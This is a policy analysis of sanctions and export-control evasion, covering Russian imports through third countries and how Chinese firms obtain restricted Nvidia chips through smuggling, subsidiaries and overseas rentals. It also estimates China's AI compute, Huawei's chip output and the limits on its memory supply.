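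India is the clearest example. The April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), a Kyiv School of Economics series, covers Russia's monthly imports of tier 3.A goods, such as electronic components and cameras. In 2023, Russia bought $1 million to $10 million of these goods from India in an average month. Purchases rose to $69 million in June 2024. In July, the deputy US Treasury secretary reportedly sent India's banking association a warning. Purchases reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September.

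The delay makes sense if banks refused new business but completed payments already under way. The real fall may also be smaller than the recorded one, because the same pressure gives traders and governments a reason to hide sales to Russia.

In China the threat had less visible effect. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that the extra price Russia pays Chinese sellers did not rise immediately after the order. One reason may be that different institutions now handle the payments. USCC's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes payments through regional banks, shell companies and intermediaries, often by way of Hong Kong. A regional bank that does little business in dollars has less to lose from such a penalty. The EU now uses a similar one. In its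 April and July packages it banned transactions with eight banks and other financial institutions outside Russia, some for evading sanctions and others for links to Russia's payment messaging network.

### Where the trade went

*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) estimates that the sanctions cut direct EU exports to Russia by 73% for sanctioned goods and by 93% for high-priority goods. The study uses United Nations trade records for 2019 to 2024, covering about 5,200 products and 230 destinations. It compares sanctioned products with others, and Russia with other buyers, before and after 2022, to separate the effect of the sanctions from a general fall in trade with Russia.

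Ito estimates that the sanctions raised exports of sanctioned goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Iran by 63%. China, India and Turkey also sold more. Together these countries offset about half of the fall in EU exports in 2022 and almost all of the further fall in 2023.

Some of these sales were re-exports of European goods, and others were sales of local substitutes. To tell them apart, Ito checked whether EU exports of the same products to the countries selling to Russia had also risen. Exports to the three countries on the Caspian Sea rose somewhat, although the statistical evidence is weak. Exports to India and Turkey did not clearly increase, and exports to China clearly increased only for high-priority goods. Ito concludes that Russia mostly found new suppliers and that re-exports made up a smaller share of the sales.

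The Kyiv series covers only the 50 priority codes, and its results are less favourable to Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that Russia's total imports of these goods fell by more than half in value and have not regained their pre-war level. This is compatible with Ito's results because his sanctioned goods include a much wider range of ordinary industrial products, which are easier to replace. He also measures the offset against the previous year, so a full offset in 2023 does not restore what Russia lost in 2022.

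China's share of Russia's imports of the priority goods rose from 25–30% before the war to 75% or more, but total imports fell, so China did not fully replace the lost supply. If imports fell from 100 to 50, for example, China's sales would have risen from 25–30 to about 38, an increase of between a quarter and a half.

China took over nearly all of Russia's supply of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another, and had 95% of it by 2025. But Hong Kong became the main source of processors and other integrated circuits, and it probably re-exports many Western-made chips. Even so, Risinger and colleagues find that Hong Kong's monthly sales of tier 1 chips barely match what Dutch suppliers alone sent in 2021, about $20 million a month.

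Re-exports through Kazakhstan and its neighbours are harder to establish. Risinger and Hilgenstock see little evidence of large-scale re-exports of the priority goods. Network equipment is an exception, because shipments of it to the region from Sweden, the United States and Latvia rose. It was also one of the two products the EU stopped selling to Kyrgyzstan.

### How much more does Russia pay?

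Estimates of the extra price depend heavily on which price is used for comparison. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate that in 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers about 300% more for priority goods than China's other customers did, or about four times as much. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war, and that premium has recently declined.

Both figures can be right. Suppose Chinese sellers charge other customers $10 for a part that costs $30 on average worldwide. If they charge Russia $40, Russia pays 300% more than their other customers but only 33% more than the world price. Russia's other suppliers also charge it little extra for tier 3.A electronics, and less than the world price for tier 2.

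The 300% figure probably overstates the effect of sanctions. Russia was already paying China extra in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same goods, and customs codes group cheap and expensive chips together. A study by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies avoids part of this problem by measuring the change over time. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russia and by 9% for other buyers from 2021 to 2024. After an 87% increase, a fixed budget buys 53% as much as it did in 2021.

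### What customs records miss

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers estimate its imports by adding up the sales other countries report. The UAE, which supplied about 5% of Russia's priority goods in 2023, reports no product-level figures, and Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. When Risinger and colleagues checked official statistics against individual shipment records, they found that sellers, apparently including China and Hong Kong, reported less than Russia received. Russia's imports therefore fell by less than the official statistics show, but the size of the difference is unknown.

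The records also do not show who made a product or who finally used it. China and Hong Kong import so many Western chips that researchers cannot identify the part that goes on to Russia. They cannot separate a missile factory's purchases from a hospital's either.

### Do sanctions stop supply, or only make it dearer?

A common view is that sanctions on Russia raise costs and cause delays more than they stop supply. Machine tools fit this view well. Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts are the only priority tier in which Russia's imports have risen since 2022, and Russia pays China about four times what other customers pay. EU officials describe their aim in similar terms. Kallas said the October listings should make weapons production "harder, slower and more expensive".

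The sanctions did more than raise the price of chips for Russia. Its demand for processors must have grown as its arms factories expanded, so if price were the only obstacle, its spending should have risen. Instead, the recorded value of its purchases fell along with the quantity, because Russia could not replace its former suppliers at any price it was willing to pay.

Weapons factories may still have had enough chips, because the government can give them first claim on scarce supplies and leave civilian industry with the shortage. Russia also seems to have stockpiled. Its tier 1 imports from the Netherlands jumped to $63 million in December 2021, about three times the usual monthly amount.

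Delay is the least documented part of the claim, because customs records show when goods were shipped but not when they were ordered. The best evidence is from 2022, when priority imports fell to well under half their earlier level before Chinese supplies recovered late in the year. That was a delay of months, and Russia has had new suppliers since then. China's total exports to Russia grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, according to the Bank of Finland's institute BOFIT (2026). If exports of priority goods grew at the same rate, some of the shortage that the Kyiv researchers measured up to 2025 has since eased.

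## How do Chinese companies still get restricted chips?

Chinese companies get restricted AI chips in three main ways. Smugglers ship the chips to China through other countries, Chinese companies' subsidiaries buy them abroad, and data centres outside China rent out remote access to them. Smuggling has always been illegal. BIS holds that unlicensed sales to subsidiaries were illegal too, though some officials doubted it. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

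Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". Courts have confirmed only a tiny part of the smuggling, so any such total depends on allegations, trade statistics and assumptions about the black market.

### Smuggling through third countries

In most of the alleged schemes, a little-known company orders far more servers than its business seems to need, misleads the seller about where they are going, and passes them on. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four US federal cases since 2025.

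In one of the few proven cases, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the US Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips.

The biggest cases are still allegations. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald writes that OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers in that case. Those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. It is hard to believe they all stayed there, but this does not show who knew where they went. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty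 to running a smuggling operation.

Some shipments go through close American allies. *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (Morales, 2026) describes Taiwanese indictments over servers containing one of Nvidia's best chips. Authorities stopped 56 of the 64 servers because of problems with their documents, but the other eight got through. Counting other shipments, 74 servers allegedly reached China, or about 600 chips at eight per server.

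According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, which got them from a company owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces alone cannot prove smuggling, because a developer could have rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia.

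### How many chips have smugglers moved?

In June 2025, the think tank CNAS published one of the first careful estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China (CNAS 2025). It used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases and estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

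In April 2026, Epoch AI used two methods to estimate chip smuggling. The first added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with each unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. This could be too high, because prosecutors have not proved most of the allegations, or too low, because it includes only cases that came to light. The second method estimated the size of the black market from the number of sellers and the scale of their deals.

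Overall, Epoch AI estimated the total at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Its second method uses parts of the CNAS estimate, so the two studies are not independent.

Trade statistics offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to hide a sale when a server leaves Malaysia, but China can still record the server as an ordinary import even if exporting it broke American law. The gap of more than $3 billion would pay for about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

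The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The firm consistently finds that more chips leave the factories than data centres outside China report installing. Much of its data is private, but it also cites public trade figures, in which China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China.

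That ratio is weaker evidence of smuggling than it seems, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so a legal server that passes through Malaysia also widens the gap. Prices are better evidence. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is about the price of an eight-chip AI server and far more than that of an ordinary server.

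Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the 1.5 gigawatts into "up to 1.5 million" chips, or one kilowatt per chip. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. The same power would run about 750,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about two kilowatts each, with the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s.

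| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Model based on known cases | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, allegations only | To end of 2025 | Sum of indictments and press reports | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, overall | To end of 2025 | Allegations and black-market sales | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 |
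| Epoch AI, Malaysia only | 2024–2025 | Gap in trade statistics | More than $3 billion of chips |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Factory shipments minus known data centres; trade data | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 1.1 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents |

The SemiAnalysis figure is near or above the top of Epoch AI's range, but it covers most of an additional year, in which smuggling and prices both seem to have risen. Public data support only part of the figure. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that is about 220,000 chips, which would use less than half a gigawatt. The rest depends on earlier years, on private data, and on the firm's belief that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. It is fairly safe to conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled. A total of more than a million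 is plausible, but nobody outside SemiAnalysis can check it.

A lack of demand is unlikely to have limited how many restricted chips Chinese companies obtained. Quartz reported Chinese plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, allegedly combined several of these routes. According to Grunewald, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It put servers in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

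This was generally legal as long as Megaspeed was not really a Chinese company, which is open to doubt. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When *New York Times* reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents carried out an on-site check in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

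Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that there is no evidence of chip smuggling. No public finding shows that he knew of any illegal shipment.

| Claim | Who makes it | Reply or status |
|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips were missing. | Nvidia's own audit in late 2025 | Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. |
| Some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. | US officials suspect this | Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. |
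| Alice Huang helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, in deals worth at least $7.5 billion. | Two people who know her, in a press report | Unproven; some of these may be Megaspeed's chips. |
| Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. | US officials suspect this | Unproven in public. |
| Nvidia may have influenced the investigation. | House Democrats have asked for records | The Justice Department's statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. |

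*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is almost the sum of the $4.6 billion and the $7.5 billion, so it may be the same money.

When Singapore detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials on the case to ask what was going on. The Justice Department later took over the case. The senior Democrats on two House committees asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick whether anyone had halted or transferred the inquiry because of this contact, and set a deadline of 1 December for documents. The order of events alone does not show that Nvidia's contact caused the transfer.

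### Purchases by overseas subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia and have it buy the chips openly. Since November 2023, BIS's rules have required a licence for such a sale if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiary is.

This requirement came into doubt in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had moved some older licence requirements to a different part of the regulations, so compliance staff began to ask whether BIS had also stopped enforcing those. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some Chinese subsidiaries received advanced chips on the assumption that American rules did not apply.

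An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington on 29 May 2026, alleging that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips without restriction. On Sunday 31 May, BIS published guidance saying that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" when the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. The word "continue" reflects BIS's position that the requirement never lapsed. Officials elsewhere in the administration spent the following week arguing over whether it had.

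BIS probably has the better legal argument. An agency does not repeal a rule by announcing that it will not enforce it, let alone repeal the older rule on which it was built. But the 2025 announcement gave sellers some reason to doubt that the license requirements still applied, and the November 2026 rule gives that doubt some support. Morrison Foerster says the new rule "restores prior license requirements" for several groups of countries, which suggests that those requirements may not have been in force.

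If BIS's view is correct, companies that sold chips to these subsidiaries can be liable for sales as far back as November 2023. The number of chips they sold this way is unknown.

### Renting chips in foreign data centres

Renting chips abroad was legal because export law covers the movement of items. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import.

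For training a model, renting chips abroad is nearly as good as owning them, because training produces a file of weights that the developer can copy home. But the rented chips stay outside China, where a government or supplier can cut off access, so renting gives Washington more leverage than smuggling does.

Nvidia began to limit overseas rentals of its chips to Chinese companies before the government did. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company told its cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. Under that quota, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could still rent up to 4,900 of them to Chinese customers.

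### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule does not license renting as such. It attaches a condition to the chips, wherever in the world they are:

1. A seller needs a licence to ship AI chips or servers if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.
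2. "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, added up over all the chips serving those customers. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758). TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts it at about 330 of the newer B200s.
3. Data centres that share resources and workloads over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer over several linked sites. Indirect access also counts, such as a reseller training a model for a Chinese company.
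4. The condition continues to apply after delivery. If an operator with no Chinese customers later takes on enough of them to pass the limit, it needs a licence then, even if it bought the chips second-hand.
5. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".
6. Sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

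Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the data-centre limit if the operator meets reporting and due-diligence conditions. The exemption lets a Chinese online shop keep serving foreign customers from nearby data centres. Systems that generate text, images, video or code do not qualify.

The limit is low for anyone training a leading model, which takes tens of thousands of chips. If 758 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A company could rent below the limit from several unconnected operators, but training one large model that way would be awkward. Training small models and answering users' requests are much easier to divide up.

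Chips that stay in the United States are a larger gap in the controls. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not obviously apply to these chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export control law to remote access.

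### The first effects

The rule disrupted the South-East Asian market within three weeks, mostly because companies stopped trading before BIS had refused anyone a licence. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks suspended loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites the firm's count of $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled.

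Smugglers also adapted by looking to Europe for supplies. They were doing so by 8 December, when a shortage of chips was threatening to slow AI development in China, according to *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). Downing gave the black-market price of a B300 system in early November as $2.8 million, and a month later Morales valued the servers in the Taiwanese case at $4 million to $5 million each. These prices also suggest a shortage, but only roughly, because they may be for different equipment.

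On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them in foreign data centres.

### What can inspectors check?

BIS has to enforce a rule it apparently did not want. Its announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, the former official, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Commerce had held up action on Megaspeed for months.

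BIS is also small. Its budget for covering every kind of controlled export was about $191 million in fiscal 2024 and about $235 million in 2026. Megaspeed alone spent around 20 times that much on Nvidia servers. BIS has fewer than 600 staff, and as of 2025 one officer in Singapore was responsible for checks across South-East Asia. In China, inspectors can visit a buyer only if the Chinese government agrees.

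The government has so few inspectors that it relies on companies to check their own customers. Fortune (2026) describes corporate compliance programmes as the "intended" remedy for a growing number of smuggling cases. But sellers lose revenue when they turn a customer away, so they have little incentive to check carefully.

A visit can confirm that a server is at its declared address that day, but not where it will be next month or who is using it over the network. Even counting the chips is difficult. Nvidia, which had a strong incentive to find Megaspeed's chips and far more money than BIS, at first located only about 86,000 of the 136,000. It told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

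*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that export controls rely on verifying how chips are used and detecting diversion, but provide no way to do either. For rented chips, the best available evidence of use is the operator's records. Cloud companies already log which chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Software can also recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers have tested it only on customers who were not trying to disguise their work. Neither method reveals whether a customer is a front for somebody else.

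### Should chips report their location?

The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

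Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer because the signal can't be sped up.

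Nvidia's recent chips already have such keys, and in late 2025 the company developed optional software that works in a similar way. Nvidia opposes a legal requirement, arguing that a built-in control would give hackers a target and drive away foreign buyers. The hacking risk depends on the design, since software that only answers a timed message is much less dangerous than a switch that can turn a chip off. Losing buyers is a real concern in China, whose internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, but it is a weaker argument against tracking chips that nobody may legally send there.

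Other objections concern how well the checks would work. The checks would not cover chips already in China unless someone updated their software, and a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet. An expert with enough time might extract a chip's key and use it to answer the checks from somewhere else. Ansari argues that the standard should be hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip can be made secure against a determined state.

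Location checks would also not stop Chinese companies from renting chips, because rented chips stay where they are allowed to be. Meters that measure what a chip computes would help more, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Location checks would do much less, but BIS, a small agency, could use them to identify chips that had stopped responding and send inspectors to those addresses first.

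## How much AI computing power does China have, and how much can it make?

Around the start of 2026, Chinese companies had access to AI chips with the combined power of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a seventh of the world's total. About a third of that power came from Chinese-designed chips. The rest came from foreign-designed chips that were legally imported, smuggled or rented in data centres abroad. Huawei is raising its output quickly, but in 2026 it will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. It has too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make more good chips, and each of its chips is much weaker than Nvidia's.

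### Adding up the sources

Nobody has a reliable count of China's AI chips, so researchers estimate the number from each source separately. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the following medians and 90% ranges in H100-equivalents, measured by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
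| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. H20s make up nearly half of it, with 1.5 million chips each counted as 0.15 of an H100. An H20 can generate answers faster than an H100, however, so the total understates China's capacity for inference. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic figure. Alibaba has sold about 470,000 of its own chips, but together they equal only 70,500 H100s.

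The estimates for smuggling and renting are much less precise. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000. For rented chips, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates 670,000 to 9 million, with the low end more likely. Chinese customers would have to rent every chip on the market to reach 9 million.

A companion article by ChinaTalk started from demand, estimating how much computing power China needs to train its models and serve its users. According to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, the two methods gave 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The close agreement is partly luck, because business use, the largest category of inference in the demand estimate, depends on a guess that Chinese companies use about 40% as much as American ones.

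Official Chinese figures are hard to use as a check on other estimates. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports 788 billion billion 16-bit operations per second for June 2025, which equals about 800,000 H100s. A government speech, pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader, gives twice that for the end of 2025. Chinese companies could hardly have installed another 800,000 H100-equivalents in six months, so the two figures probably measure different things.

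American companies own far more AI computing power than Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled and rented chips. That share is consistent with ChinaTalk's figures for the other two sources.

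China's share of the world's AI computing power is probably falling. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100 chips in 2026, more than the roughly 20 million that all the leading chip designers combined had sold by the end of 2025. China also rents more than a third of its computing power, and the November 2026 rule lets the US government cut off much of that rented supply from February 2027.

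### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size for Epoch AI from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof show roughly how much power the servers below can draw. One group of buildings had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Four others had enough to support 286 megawatts, and moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of them were running.

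Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. They estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee.

Horinger is closer to Colossus 2 in electricity than in computing capacity. Horinger's operating buildings have 170 megawatts for their servers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its computing capacity, so Colossus 2 provides about two and a half times as much computing per watt.

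China has the electricity to run less efficient chips but lacks enough of them. Tom's Hardware, writing about a one-gigawatt data centre for the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, notes that China can build one much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. At Horinger's ratio, a gigawatt of servers would take about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output in 2026.

The Horinger site in China is now about as large as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the size of the world's largest has since doubled every seven months, while Horinger should reach only about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger today. The size of a single site matters mainly for training, which works best when all the chips are close together.

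### From 1.5 million chips to less than 4%

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the chips' published speeds.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents per chip | Total |
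|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary low-power memory, probably from CXMT | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the 2024 stockpile | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.51 | 40,000 |

These add up to 1.5 million chips and about 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's own total of 880,000.

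Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, 3.9 times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also 6.6 times as powerful on average, with each equivalent to 3.9 H100s, compared with 0.59 for Huawei's. Huawei's total output will therefore equal about 880,000 H100s, or 3.8% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI says this share could be at most 6%, given the uncertainties in its estimate.

Comparing chips by peak arithmetic speed makes Huawei's look worse than they are for some uses. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and can read 8 terabytes per second from memory. Huawei's 950DT can read 4 terabytes per second. If it costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, it provides the same memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300. This matters to a company whose main business is running AI models for users.

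### Why memory is the tightest limit

An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks before the American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, enough for about 1.6 million of these chips. Samsung delivered 7 million of the stacks in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up this stock in 2026.

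Huawei will then depend mainly on CXMT, which is new to making HBM. HBM is built in layers, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. At the end of 2025, CXMT was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM (a wafer is a silicon disc on which many dies are made at once). SemiAnalysis, the firm behind Patel and colleagues' study, expects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

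It takes about five months to turn a new wafer into a finished AI chip, so much of the growth in 2026 won't add to Huawei's output until 2027. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese designers also want high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

Beijing seems to agree that memory is the main problem. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to loosen the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

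Huawei can make the 950PR without HBM. The chip's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the 950DT's rate. Huawei designed it for processing users' prompts, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed, and saves its HBM for the chips that generate the answers.

### Smaller dies on an older process

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies to match the available memory. Patel and colleagues estimate its capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calculate that less than 10% of this capacity would yield more than a million Ascend dies. But Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre lines are running at over 93% of capacity, so extra Ascend dies would probably displace phone processors and other chips. Huawei is also building its own factories.

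The dies themselves are the larger problem. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC. Its next process will increase that density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past a 5-nanometre-class process before 2030.

Large dies are especially costly for SMIC. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is:

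Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor die of 137 square millimetres, with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, but 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies from each wafer. The 950 has a third less computing power than the 910C, but each wafer would still produce about twice as much computing power in total. (Real yields are higher than the formula suggests, since designers can switch off the faulty parts of some dies.)

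This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip is slower than its predecessor. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire read the drop in speed as a sign that SMIC was struggling, and suggested that TSMC might have made nearly all the dies for the earlier Ascend chips.

### Packaging and software

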